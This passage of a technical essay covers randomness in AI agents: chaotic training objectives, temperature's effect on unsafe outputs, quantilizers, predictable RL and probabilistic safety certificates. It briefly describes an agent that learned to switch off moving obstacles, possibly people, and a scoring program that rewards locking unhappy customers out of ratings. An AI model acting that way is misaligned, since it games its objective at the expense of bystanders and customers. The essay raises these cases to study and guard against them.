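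Larger models may be less sensitive to the seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models' predictions first became more similar, then less so. Later in training, the larger models' predictions slowly became more similar again, but the smaller models' never did. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones. However, similar probabilities on ordinary text don't guarantee similar refusals. Chang and colleagues found the effect of the pretraining run at all three model sizes they tested, though the largest had only a billion parameters.

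### When the training objective is jagged

Many learning algorithms change a policy's parameters slightly in whichever direction improves its total score. This works if a small change in the parameters has a small effect on the score. Wang, Herbert and Gao show in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) that chaos in the closed loop can break this condition.

The total score usually gives later rewards less weight. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where γ is the discount factor. Now change one parameter by a tiny amount δ. If the Lyapunov exponent is λ, the trajectory after t steps has shifted by about δ·e^(λt), so that step changes the total by about

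δ·e^(λt)·γᵗ = δ·e^((λ + ln γ)t).

If λ is below −ln γ, this effect shrinks with time, and the change in the total is proportional to δ. If λ is above −ln γ, the effect grows until the two trajectories are as far apart as the system allows, after about ln(1/δ)/λ steps. The discount at that point is δ^p, where

p = −ln γ / λ,

so the total can change by an amount of that order. Since p is less than 1, the score can be jagged at every scale and have no slope for the algorithm to follow.

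For γ = 0.99, a common choice, the threshold −ln γ is about 0.01 per step. The walking robots that Young and Pugeault trained with Dreamer V3 had an exponent of about 0.16, which gives p ≈ 0.063. Changing a parameter by a millionth could then change the score by about 0.4, when the largest possible effect is about 1. To halve the effect, the learner would have to make the parameter change about 60,000 times smaller.

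The theorem describes a worst case. Wang and colleagues note that a constant cost gives a smooth objective, however chaotic the motion. Young and Pugeault's balancing pole, which moved chaotically but earned a steady reward, may be a milder example of this. The theorem also assumes infinitely long runs. With finite runs and smooth physics, the objective always has a slope, though it may be too steep to be useful.

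To test for jaggedness, Wang and colleagues pick many parameter settings close to one point and measure how much the score varies among them. On a smooth objective, halving the spread of the settings cuts the variance of the score to about a quarter. This happened for a simple, non-chaotic pendulum. For the acrobot, a chaotic pendulum with two joints, the variance fell only to about 55 per cent of its original value, and for a hopping robot to about 70 per cent. Plots of the score along a line of nearby settings were consistent with these results. For the acrobot and the hopping robot, the curve became rougher as γ rose, and at γ = 0.99 it had no visible slope.

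Jaggedness makes both training and safety testing less reliable. If tiny parameter changes can alter a robot's performance, tests done before an update are weak evidence about how the robot will behave after it. Randomising the actions can help, because it averages the score over many trajectories. But Wang and colleagues give an example in which the jaggedness remains as the randomness shrinks towards zero.

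### Learners that never settle

Learning can be chaotic when two agents adapt to each other. *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) studies two players who repeatedly play rock-paper-scissors. Each player has a probability for each move and increases the probability of moves that do better than average. Suppose a win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, and the opponent plays rock half of the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Paper then scores 0.25 on average, rock 0 and scissors −0.25, so the player shifts towards paper. The opponent then shifts towards scissors, and so on.

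The players draw their moves at random, but the equations contain no random draws because they describe only how the probabilities change, in the limit of very small adjustments. When ties paid nothing, the probabilities followed regular loops. The researchers then made each tie pay one player a small amount at the other's expense. With a tie payment of 0.25, learning was chaotic from three of the five starting points for which they list exponents, and the exponents reached 0.049 per unit of time. With a payment of 0.5, it was chaotic from four of the five. Regular and chaotic paths lay so close together that one could not tell in advance which kind would follow from a given starting point.

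According to game theory, players should choose each move a third of the time in this game. The chaotic learners never settled on that strategy, but over the long run they earned the same average payoff as if they had. Their payoffs just varied more. An observer could therefore forecast the players' long-run average payoffs but not their strategies far ahead. Sato and colleagues add that chaos may keep the learning going, because a cleverer opponent could exploit a player whose learning follows a regular pattern.

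In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer randomly generated two-player games with many moves and found three distinct regimes. Depending on the game and on how the players learn, learning settles on a single outcome, settles on one of a great many, or stays chaotic. Galla and Farmer expected chaos to be more common in larger games. According to *Coupled Replicator Equations*, players who gradually forget old results can fall into repeating cycles, irregular bursts or chaos. Developers who train game-playing agents against each other therefore can't assume that longer training will make the strategies settle. But these models describe players with a simple table of probabilities, so they don't show how often large neural networks behave this way.

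### Rounding errors in a training loop

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, one program typically generates the answers and another calculates how to change the model. Both use the same parameters, but they round differently and so give each token slightly different probabilities. The answers therefore come from a slightly different policy from the one being trained. Thinking Machines Lab, whose batch-invariant kernels made the Feynman completions identical, tested whether this difference matters by training in three ways a model with about 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems.

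In the first run, the training program did not account for the mismatch. The reward rose for a time and then collapsed. The researchers measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two sets of probabilities are identical. The divergence spiked around step 318, at about the same time as the collapse, so the spike may have been a symptom as much as a cause.

The second run used importance weighting, a correction also used to estimate how often rare harmful answers occur. It weighted each token by its probability in the training program divided by its probability in the generating program. The divergence stayed near 0.001 with occasional spikes, and training went smoothly. But Daneshmand and colleagues couldn't use this correction for a deterministic recovery controller, which has no probability distribution to divide by.

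In the third run, the two programs calculated bit-for-bit identical numbers, so the divergence was zero throughout, and training again went smoothly. Each remedy prevented the collapse, so the uncorrected mismatch was very probably part of the cause. The second run shows that a small mismatch is harmless if the training program corrects for it. The experiment is evidence that rounding errors can destabilise training, though it covered only one model and one type of task. It didn't measure a Lyapunov exponent, so it isn't evidence that the training was chaotic.

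## Deciding whether and how much an agent should randomise

After training, an agent no longer needs random actions to learn. Whether it should still choose actions at random depends mostly on how much of the situation it can observe and whether anyone is trying to exploit the agent.

### Why a fully informed agent can do without

The standard mathematical model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process. The agent sees the full situation s, takes an action a, receives a reward R(s, a) and moves to a new situation s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). Nothing from further back affects what happens next. Such a process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, as Parr (2024), in *Policy Search*, a set of lecture slides, explains with the Bellman equation:

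V*(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V*(s′)].

Here V*(s) is the highest average total reward the agent can obtain from s, γ is the discount factor, and the sum runs over all possible next situations. The expression in brackets is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards. A stochastic policy gets a weighted average of these values, which can't exceed the largest of them. Suppose that turning left at a junction is worth 8 to the delivery robot and turning right is worth 5. If the robot turns left with probability 0.7, it receives 7.1 on average, but if it always turns left, it receives 8. When two actions are worth the same, randomising between them doesn't change the average reward.

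The theorem assumes that the agent maximises a single average, so a separate limit on harm can change the result. Suppose a fast route earns 10 but has a 0.02 probability of an accident, a slow route earns 6 with no accidents, and the operator allows an average of 0.01 accidents per trip. A deterministic policy has to take the slow route. A policy that picks each route with probability 0.5 earns 8 on average and just meets the limit. But each trip on the fast route still has a 0.02 probability of an accident, so an operator who wants every trip to stay below 0.01 should not accept this mixture.

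### Opponents who look for a pattern

The theorem also assumes that the environment doesn't react to the policy itself. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who works out a player's deterministic rule can win every round. A player who chooses each move with probability one third wins, ties and loses equally often, whatever the opponent does. But the random player also only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, when playing paper would win every time.

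The refund agent faces a similar opponent in people who make false claims. Suppose the company can afford to have a human check one claim in ten. If the agent sends every claim above 100 dollars for checking, people who discover the rule will claim 99 dollars. If it selects each claim with probability 0.1, someone who makes 20 false claims has an 88 per cent chance of having at least one checked. The seed has to stay secret. The randomness is harmless in itself, since checking a claim and not checking it are both acceptable.

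### Situations the agent cannot tell apart

Randomising can also help an agent that doesn't see the full situation. Parr takes an example from Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. An agent starts in the first of three squares in a corridor and must reach a goal just beyond the third. It can choose left or right, and it loses 1 point for each step. In the middle square the two actions are reversed, so choosing right moves the agent left. All three squares look the same to the agent.

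An agent that always goes right moves back and forth between the first two squares for ever, and one that always goes left never leaves the first square. If the agent goes right with probability p, solving the equations for the three squares gives an average score of

−(4 − 2p) / (p(1 − p)).

| Probability of going right | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | −82.11 |
| 0.5 | −12.00 |
| 0.59 | −11.66 |
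| 0.95 | −44.21 |

The best probability is about 0.59, but a coin toss does almost as well. The two nearly deterministic policies, which take a random action on one step in ten, do far worse.

Better information would help much more than the best random policy. An agent that counts its steps can reach the goal by going right, left, then right, for a score of −3. Designers should therefore first try to give an agent the memory or observation it lacks, and randomise only if they can't.

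Sometimes an agent lacks information because it failed to learn it. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (Rahme, 2022) gives the example of an agent that has to name the animal in a photograph in as few guesses as possible. If its first guess about an unfamiliar photograph is wrong, a deterministic policy repeats that guess forever. With ten possible labels, random guessing takes ten attempts on average. Memory is again the better remedy, because an agent that never repeats a failed guess needs 5.5 attempts on average, even if it knows nothing about the photograph.

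Rahme considers it wasteful to add the same amount of randomness everywhere. An agent should instead randomise more where it is less sure. An agent that recognises cats perfectly but confuses wolves with dogs should vary its guesses only for photographs that might show a wolf or a dog.

### Whether noise can beat a good method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *Worse Than Random* (2008) that adding randomness improves a method only if some step in it does worse than random. Suppose the average place is worth −10 and you are standing in a lava pit worth −100. Running in a random direction gains 90 on average, but walking to a place you know to be safe would gain more.

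Yudkowsky's other example is a lock with 160,000 possible combinations. A method that keeps entering the same wrong combination never opens it. Entering random combinations is better, taking 160,000 attempts on average, but a deterministic method that tries each combination once is better still, taking about 80,000 on average.

An agent doesn't need to randomise to get the best average score if its environment doesn't react to its policy. A stochastic policy is a fixed rule f(s, e) that takes the state s and random bits e as inputs. Its average score is an average over the possible values of e, so at least one value must do at least as well as the average. Fixing e at that value gives a deterministic policy that is no worse.

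A follow-up post, *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, examines an apparent counterexample. The algorithm combines several experts' predictions, giving more weight to those who have been right more often. A randomised version has a better mathematical guarantee, and this advantage comes from assuming the worst case. Yudkowsky rules out exploration as the reason, because the algorithm receives the same feedback whatever it predicts.

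Suppose experts with 70 per cent of the weight predict rain and the rest predict sun. If the weights are accurate probabilities, following the majority is wrong 30 per cent of the time. Predicting rain with probability 0.7 and sun with probability 0.3 is wrong 42 per cent of the time, so randomising makes the predictions worse. But if an adversary who knows the method can choose the weather, the majority prediction is wrong every time, whereas the random one is wrong at most 70 per cent of the time.

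Defenders of randomised methods, among them the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reply that the worst case matters. Suppose an auditor has to find out which half of a 1,000-entry list contains all 250 faulty entries. If the auditor checks entries in a fixed order, an adversary who knows that order can arrange the list so that the auditor needs 251 checks. If the auditor picks entries at random, each pick has a one-in-four chance of being faulty, so four checks are enough on average.

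Yudkowsky answers that "worst case" here means an opponent who can read everything about the method except its random bits. Without such an opponent, a fixed order unrelated to the list's own order works just as well as a random one. The two sides therefore agree on the mathematics but disagree about how often to plan for such an opponent. Planning for one is reasonable when an AI agent is open to the public, because attackers search for requests that work.

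Randomising can also help when there is no opponent. The proof shows that some value of e is at least as good as the average, but not which one, and finding it may take more computation than drawing one at random. Identical agents may also need to act differently from each other. If two copies of a robot reach a narrow doorway at the same moment and follow the same deterministic policy, they will both go or both wait. If each tosses a coin to decide, there is a 50% chance in each round that exactly one goes, so they need two rounds on average. Giving the robots different serial numbers and letting the lower number go first would solve the problem without randomness.

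### Randomness as a safeguard

A random draw can limit the damage when an agent's goal is slightly wrong. Suppose the refund agent chooses the response that a scoring program predicts will get the best customer ratings. If locking unhappy customers out of the rating page scores highest, an agent that always takes the top-scoring response will lock them out every time.

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a design called a quantilizer to deal with this problem. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the responses that experienced staff give to similar complaints. It ranks these actions by score, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and draws one of the remaining actions at random, with the same relative probabilities as before.

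If the trusted distribution gives an action a probability b(a), the quantilizer gives it a probability Q(a) of at most b(a)/q. Let c(a) be the expected harm from the action, which is never negative. Then

Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ b(a)·c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If q is 0.01 and the staff cause harm once in a million responses, the quantilizer causes harm at most once in 10,000. It reaches this limit only if every harmful response scores in the top 1 per cent, which makes harmful responses a hundred times as common there as in the whole distribution. The limit holds even if the designers don't know which responses are harmful or what is wrong with the scoring program.

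A simple way to build one is to draw 1,000 candidate responses from the trusted distribution and pick at random from the ten with the highest scores. Drawing only 100 candidates and always taking the best one has the same upper limit on the chance of harm, because the chance that 100 draws include a harmful response is at most 100 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 10,000. So the protection comes from taking a limited number of candidates from a trusted source, not from making the final choice hard to predict.

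The guarantee is useless when the trusted distribution's harm rate is at least as high as q. If the staff cause harm in 2 per cent of responses and q is 0.01, the formula gives a limit of 200 per cent. A smaller q generally leads to higher-scoring actions but weakens the guarantee.

The limit also applies to a single draw, so the risk still builds up over many decisions. If harm depends on a combination of actions, the factors can multiply. An agent that quantilizes three successive actions with q = 0.01 may make a harmful combination a million (100³) times as likely, which uses up the whole margin in this example. Quantilizing complete plans avoids this.

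The designers must also know how often the trusted distribution itself leads to harm, and confirming a rate of one in a million takes about three million trials without harm. Some actions are harmless only while they are rare. One employee who waives an identity check for a regular customer does little damage, but thousands of copies of an agent doing so would attract fraud.

### What temperature does to an unsafe option

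Operators of language models usually control randomness through the temperature. Lowering it makes unlikely options rarer and the most likely option more common, whether or not that option is safe. A lower temperature is therefore not necessarily safer, though people often assume it is.

Suppose a model chooses between an unsafe option with probability p at temperature 1 and a safe one with probability 1 − p. At temperature T, the probability of the unsafe option becomes

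p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

At a temperature of 0.5, this formula squares both probabilities and rescales them. An unsafe option with probability 0.1 falls to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.81), or about 1.2 per cent. One with probability 0.6 rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69 per cent, and at temperature zero the agent always chooses it.

The effect on average harm therefore depends on the mix of requests. The last column of the table is for a mix in which a tenth of requests have an unsafe option with probability 0.6 and the rest have one with probability 0.02.

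| Temperature | Starting at 0.02 | Starting at 0.1 | Starting at 0.6 | Average harm over all requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 25% | 55% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 60% | 7.8% |
| 0.65 | 0.25% | 3.3% | 65% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 1.2% | 69% | 7.0% |
| 0.2 | almost 0 | 0.002% | 88% | 8.8% |
| 0 (greedy) | 0 | 0 | 100% | 10% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 reduces average harm at first, because the model almost stops giving unsafe answers to the ordinary requests, which make up nine tenths of the total. Below about 0.65, the growing danger from the other tenth of requests outweighs this gain. Greedy decoding causes more harm on average than sampling at temperature 1.

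Users can try again, so the risk over many attempts matters as well as the average. At temperature 1, someone who sends one of the ordinary requests 50 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting an unsafe answer. At 0.5 the chance is about 2 per cent, and with greedy decoding it is zero. An operator who worries mainly about persistent attackers may therefore prefer a lower temperature than one who worries about average harm. The difference is relevant in practice because repeated sampling of real models has found many requests that produce harm only rarely.

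Greedy decoding picks an unsafe option whenever that option is more likely than each alternative, even if its probability is below one half. Suppose that at temperature 1 the refund agent has a 0.4 probability of paying without checking the order and a 0.2 probability of each of three safe actions. The agent acts safely 60 per cent of the time at that temperature, about 43 per cent of the time at temperature 0.5, and never with greedy decoding.

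Operators can also cut off unlikely options instead of lowering the temperature. In nucleus sampling, one of the methods that *Stochastic CHAOS* describes, the software draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a chosen limit. A limit of 0.95 removes the unsafe option from the ordinary requests in the example, because the safe option alone has a probability of 0.98. In the other tenth of requests, the unsafe option keeps its probability of 0.6, so average harm is 6 per cent, lower than at any temperature in the table. But an unsafe option with probability 0.1 would keep that probability under this limit, and the cut-off also removes useful but rare answers.

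These figures treat a whole answer as a single choice. A real model applies the temperature to every token, and a harmful answer can begin with the same words as a harmless one. The formula shows why a lower temperature might backfire, but an evaluator has to measure whether it does.

### Loops and other costs of too little randomness

Too little randomness can also stop a language model from finishing its task. Farid ran greedy decoding for 320 tokens from each of 40 prompts in two small models, GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. In each model, 37 of the 40 runs ended up repeating a passage, typically a little over 20 tokens long.

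A loop becomes harder to leave the longer it runs, because the repeated text in the context makes further repetition more likely. Farid measured the gap in score between the repeated token and the highest-scoring alternative, at the point in each cycle where that gap was smallest. In GPT-2, the median gap was 0.36 in the second cycle, 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth. At temperature T, a gap of Δ makes the alternative e^(−Δ/T) times as likely as the repeated token. At a temperature of 0.5, these median gaps make the alternative 49 per cent as likely as the repeated token in the second cycle, 0.9 per cent in the sixth and 0.07 per cent in the twentieth.

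Raising the temperature prevents most loops but eventually makes the text incoherent. Of GPT-2's sampled texts, 68 per cent ended in a loop at a temperature of 0.3 and none did at 0.9. Farid counted a text as coherent if it was neither much more repetitive nor much more surprising than human writing, without checking whether it made sense. By this test, 82 per cent of GPT-2's texts were coherent at 0.8, but fewer than 25 per cent were at either 0.6 or 0.9.

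In the Pythia family, the larger models needed a higher temperature to escape from a loop, but they also produced coherent text over a wider range of temperatures. The largest model tested had only a billion parameters, so the results don't show how wide that range is in current frontier models.

Farid also tested a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 18 school mathematics problems. It solved 28 per cent of them at a temperature of 0.2, 61 per cent at 0.6 and 22 per cent at 1.0. Its developer recommends 0.6. At 0.2 the model kept returning to the same step, always in slightly different words, and 13 of the 18 runs used up their token limit. With so few problems, the difference between 0.2 and 0.6 could be due to chance.

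Adding randomness after a loop has started is less effective. When Farid's software raised the temperature on detecting a loop, exact loops in GPT-2 fell from 68 to 6 per cent of texts, but 94 per cent of the texts were still repetitive. The repeated passage stayed in the context and continued to influence every new token. If an agent keeps making the same failed tool call, it may therefore help to remove the failed attempts from the context as well as sample again. Nobody has yet established whether tool replies usually break or reinforce such loops.

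*Stochastic CHAOS* (January 2026) makes a broader case against deterministic inference. It argues that giving a single fixed answer per prompt hides how a model fails when the prompt changes slightly, causes tests to miss some abilities of larger models, and rules out methods that compare several lines of reasoning. It also argues that determinism helps attackers, because a harmful request that works once will work every time.

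The argument about reasoning is sound for methods that vote among several answers, since voting among identical answers is pointless. The argument about tests supports sampling many answers during testing, but an operator can do that and still use greedy decoding in deployment. The argument about attackers is weaker when they can retry, because a request that works one time in ten will usually work at least once in 20 attempts.

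Repeatable software also doesn't have to use greedy decoding, since SGLang's deterministic mode works with sampling. If each request has a different seed, an operator keeps the variety and can still replay any run exactly. *Stochastic CHAOS* itself distinguishes identical output from two weaker goals, which are stable frequencies of different answers and a stable meaning. A stable meaning is enough for most users of a refund agent.

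### Training agents to be easy to anticipate

People who work beside a robot may need to predict its movements. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, trained agents for this purpose. Their measure of unpredictability is the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the next situation for someone who has seen all the previous ones. Earlier researchers had tried to raise it, for instance in patrol robots that intruders shouldn't be able to anticipate. The new method lowers it by maximising

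total reward − k × entropy rate,

where k sets how much reward the agent should give up for predictability.

During training, the agent also learns a model that predicts the next situation from the current situation and action. The agent receives a penalty when the prediction is poor, so it learns to avoid actions with uncertain results as well as to randomise less. In one test, part of the floor was slippery and could spin the robot in a random direction. Agents trained with the standard algorithm PPO crossed the slippery part, whereas agents trained with the penalty consistently went around it. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also prove that some deterministic policy always achieves the lowest possible entropy rate.

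On a simulated highway, the entropy rate was −0.88 with PPO and −1.51 with the new method. (Entropy can be negative for continuous quantities such as position.) The researchers estimate the rate from the logarithm of the squared prediction error, so this drop means the typical squared error fell by almost half. The cars drove about 10 per cent more slowly and stopped overtaking. They received less reward per step, but their runs lasted longer, so their total reward rose from 18.9 to 21.0.

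The loss was often larger for simulated robots. The next table shows average results for ten trained agents per setting. Each agent took its policy's average action instead of drawing one at random.

| Weight k | Two-legged walker: reward | Entropy rate | Four-legged "ant": reward | Entropy rate | Cheetah: reward | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (PPO) | 3,145 | 0.74 | 3,014 | 0.52 | 5,192 | 0.82 |
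| 0.05 | 3,414 | −0.16 | 3,185 | 0.27 | 5,116 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 | 1,794 | −1.51 | 1,612 | −4.77 | 5,687 | −0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1,212 | −1.98 | 1,218 | −6.44 | 4,463 | −0.97 |

A small weight made all three robots more predictable with little or no loss of reward. With a weight of 0.5, the walker and the ant lost about 60 per cent of their reward. Results varied widely between runs, so the small gains in reward may be due to chance.

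In the same experiments, switching off the random draws after training made the ordinary PPO robots only slightly more predictable. They earned 23 to 28 per cent more reward when they took their average action than when they sampled, but their entropy rates fell only a little, for example from 1.01 to 0.82 for the cheetah. DDPG, an algorithm whose policies are deterministic from the start, produced a cheetah with an entropy rate of 3.84. A version of SAC trained for predictability earned about the same reward with an entropy rate of −0.02. Removing randomness from a policy therefore does little to make a robot's movements predictable if the movements themselves are complicated.

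A predictable agent isn't necessarily cautious. On a simulated roundabout, agents trained for predictability drove through at a constant high speed because the roundabout was the main source of uncertainty. In another task, the agent learned to switch off moving obstacles, although this slightly reduced its reward. In a real building, the moving obstacles might be people, so designers would have to stop the agent from getting in their way to make its surroundings more predictable. The experiments measured predictability with a trained model and didn't test whether people found the robots easier to anticipate.

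### A procedure for choosing

An operator can settle the question separately for each kind of decision an agent makes, in this order:

1. **List the actions the agent could draw, and block any that are never acceptable.** Lowering the temperature is not a substitute, since rare actions can still occur. The refund agent's software should reject a payment above the order's value, however the model came to propose it.
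2. **Ask who would gain from predicting the decision.** If somebody would, as with fraud checks, randomise among acceptable actions and keep the seed secret. If the people who need to predict the decision are colleagues or bystanders, make it as regular as possible.
3. **Look for runs in which the agent repeats a failed action.** Give it a record of what it has tried, or the information it lacks. Let it retry at random only if neither is possible.
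4. **Otherwise, take the best action every time.** If nobody trusts the score that defines "best", draw a limited number of candidates from a trusted source and choose among those.
5. **Set a language model's temperature by measurement.** Run a realistic mix of requests at several temperatures, including zero, and record the harm rate, the success rate and the share of runs that loop or don't finish. Rule out the temperatures at which the agent can't do its job, then choose the one with the least harm. If attackers can retry, compare harm over many attempts as well.
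6. **Repair the requests for which the unsafe answer is the most likely one.** They show up as requests whose harm rate rises when the temperature falls. No temperature makes them safe, so they need a filter or further training.
7. **Give each copy of the agent its own seed.** Otherwise an unlucky draw can make many copies fail on the same request at once.

The right amount of randomness may differ between the decisions a single agent makes. The refund agent could choose its tools greedily, select claims for checking at random, and write its messages at a temperature of 0.7. The operator should estimate the harm rate again with exactly these settings, because a test at one temperature is weak evidence of how the agent behaves at another.

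## Proving limits on what a randomised agent can do

A mathematical proof can sometimes show that an agent's harm rate is zero, which no number of harm-free trials can do. Such a proof can cover every possible random draw and an unlimited running time. But it applies to a mathematical model of the agent and its surroundings, so its value depends on how well that model matches reality.

### Removing unsafe actions before the draw

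The simplest method is an action mask, which takes unsafe actions off the list before the software draws one. If S(s) is the set of safe actions in situation s, the masked policy gives each safe action the probability

π′(a | s) = π(a | s) / Σ π(b | s),

where the sum runs over all the safe actions b. Every other action gets a probability of exactly zero.

Suppose the refund agent must not deny a request before it has looked up the order. At temperature 1, deny_request had a probability of 0.019. The mask sets this to zero and divides the other probabilities by 0.981, so lookup_order rises from 0.637 to 0.649. With the mask, no seed or temperature can produce a denial at this step.

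*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients* (Gros and Zanon, 2019) describes resampling, in which the agent draws actions until it gets a safe one. This gives the same probabilities as the mask, but if the safe actions have a total probability of 0.001, it takes 1,000 draws on average.

For continuous actions such as a speed, the software can instead project an unsafe action onto the safe set, replacing it with the nearest safe one. If a robot draws its speed from a bell curve with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.3, and the limit is 1, the software changes about a quarter of the speeds to exactly 1. Software that checks and replaces actions is often called a shield.

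The hard part is knowing which actions are safe. Suppose a robot moves at 2 metres per second, chooses an action every half second and needs 2 metres to stop. If it is 2.5 metres from a staircase and drives on for another half second, it causes no immediate harm but has only 1.5 metres left for braking. The shield therefore has to check more than the next step. Gros and Zanon count an action as safe only if some fallback policy can keep the machine within its limits afterwards, whatever disturbances occur.

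This requires a limit on the possible disturbances. If a wet floor can reduce braking by a fifth, the robot needs 2.5 metres to stop and must brake at once. Engineers can estimate the range of disturbances from data, but the estimate covers only what they have recorded. On a floor more slippery than the shield allows for, the robot may fall even if it never takes an action marked unsafe.

### Bounding the effect of random actions

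An operator may already trust one policy and want to know how much harm a slightly more random version could add. Imagine running both policies from the same start, with the same random events in the environment. Suppose the two policies can also share their random draws in such a way that they choose different actions with a probability of at most e at each step. They then stay on the same trajectory for T steps with a probability of at least (1 − e)ᵀ, so their trajectories differ with a probability of at most

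1 − (1 − e)ᵀ.

For e = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, this is about 9.5 per cent. If the trusted policy causes harm in at most 0.1 per cent of runs, the more random one causes harm in at most 9.6 per cent.

The smallest possible e in a given situation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' probabilities. For example, the rounding error that lowered lookup_order's score by 0.125 reduced its probability from 0.637 to 0.608, so e is 0.029. Over 20 decisions like this one, up to 45 per cent of trajectories could differ.

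The bound needs no model of the environment, because both policies act in the same one. It also holds in a chaotic loop, since it allows the trajectories to become completely different after a single disagreement. But like a quantilizer's limit, it only compares the agent with a policy the operator already trusts. It also weakens quickly. With e = 0.0001, the bound exceeds 99.99 per cent after 100,000 steps.

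The bound doesn't help if noise slightly changes every action, such as a small random push to a motor at each step, because e is then 1. A limit then has to come from the closed loop. Suppose the loop is x → 0.9x + noise, with noise of at most 0.1 in either direction. If x is between −1 and 1, the next value is at most 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 in size, so x never leaves that range. With x → 1.1x + noise, x can leave any bounded range.

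### Limiting rare losses as well as the average

Designers can also limit harm by training an agent to maximise reward while keeping its average loss below a set figure. An agent can meet this limit and still cause a rare catastrophe. The table compares the daily losses of two refund agents, in dollars.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on 9,999 days out of 10,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Loss on the remaining day | 100 | 1,000,000 |
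| Average loss | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of losing more than 1,000 | 0 | 0.01% |
| Average loss on the worst 0.1% of days | 100 | 100,000 |

Both agents meet a limit of 100 dollars on the average loss. A chance constraint instead limits the probability of a bad outcome. If it allows losses above 1,000 dollars on at most 0.1 per cent of days, both agents still pass, because it does not limit how large those losses are.

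The last row of the table shows the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases. For a loss L, it equals

the minimum over z of z + (1/α) · E[max(L − z, 0)],

where E stands for the average. For agent B with α = 0.001, the minimum is at z = 0 and comes to 100/0.001, or 100,000 dollars. A limit of 1,000 dollars on this measure would rule out agent B.

A chance constraint for a whole run can be divided among its steps. The probability that at least one step goes wrong is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps, even if the steps aren't independent. Keeping the risk at each step below 0.001 per cent therefore keeps the risk over 1,000 steps below 1 per cent.

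Designers can prove something with these constraints only if they know the true distribution of losses. Agent B has a 90 per cent chance of losing nothing in 1,000 simulated days. If that happens, the training program would estimate its risk as zero and prefer it to agent A.

### Calculating the risk in a finite model

If an agent and its environment have a finite number of states with known transition probabilities, a computer can calculate the probability of reaching a bad state. This method is called probabilistic model checking, and Gross and colleagues used it on their taxi policies.

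Consider a model with three states: routine, risky and harm. From the routine state, the agent stays there with probability 0.99 and enters the risky state with probability 0.01. From the risky state, it returns to routine with probability 0.9 and causes harm with probability 0.1. Let hₜ(s) be the probability of harm within t steps from state s. It is 1 in the harm state, and for the other two

hₜ(routine) = 0.99 · hₜ₋₁(routine) + 0.01 · hₜ₋₁(risky)

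hₜ(risky) = 0.9 · hₜ₋₁(routine) + 0.1.

Starting from h₀ = 0 for both states, the equations give these results.

| Steps | Harm, starting in routine | Harm, starting in risky |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 10.1% |
| 100 | 9.4% | 18.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 67% |

Harm is certain if the agent runs forever, because the model contains no state in which the task ends. An operator therefore has to specify how long the agent will run. If better safeguards reduced the probability of harm in the risky state from 0.1 to 0.01, the risk over 100 steps would fall from 9.4 per cent to about 1 per cent.

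The method can handle a randomised agent because the model includes the agent's probabilities. It doesn't work when there are too many states to list, or when nobody knows the transition probabilities.

### A function that does not rise on average

A certificate can limit the risk without a list of states, and for an unlimited time. It is a function B that gives each state a number and meets three conditions:

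- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the average value of B after the next step is no higher than its present value.

The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most B(s₀), the value of B in the starting state.

To prove this, we stop each run as soon as it reaches an unsafe state and keep B fixed from then on. The average of B over all runs never rises, so after T steps it is still at most B(s₀). Runs that have reached an unsafe state contribute at least 1 to this average, and the others contribute at least 0. The share of runs that have reached an unsafe state therefore can't exceed B(s₀). This bound is the same for every T, so it also applies when the runs have no time limit.

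A random quantity is a supermartingale if its expected next value is never above its present value. The function B is therefore a supermartingale certificate, which engineers also call a barrier certificate.

For example, suppose a robot on a long walkway is n steps from the edge. Each move takes it one step further away with probability 0.6 and one step closer with probability 0.4. Take B(n) = (2/3)ⁿ, which is 1 at the edge. Its average after the next move is

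0.6 · (2/3)ⁿ⁺¹ + 0.4 · (2/3)ⁿ⁻¹ = (2/3)ⁿ · (0.4 + 0.6) = (2/3)ⁿ,

so it doesn't rise. A robot that starts 10 steps from the edge has at most a 1.7 per cent chance of ever falling, and one that starts 20 steps away has at most a 0.03 per cent chance. Nobody can predict the robot's path, but the limit holds however long it walks. If both moves had a probability of 0.5, the robot would eventually fall with certainty, so no certificate could give a limit below 1.

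For a fixed number of steps, a weaker condition is enough. If the average of B rises by at most c per step, the risk over T steps is at most B(s₀) + cT. In the three-state model, let B be 0 for routine, 0.1 for risky and 1 for harm. The average then rises by 0.001 per step from the routine state and not at all from the risky one. Over 100 steps from the routine state, the limit is 10 per cent, close to the exact risk of 9.4 per cent.

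### Training a neural network as a certificate

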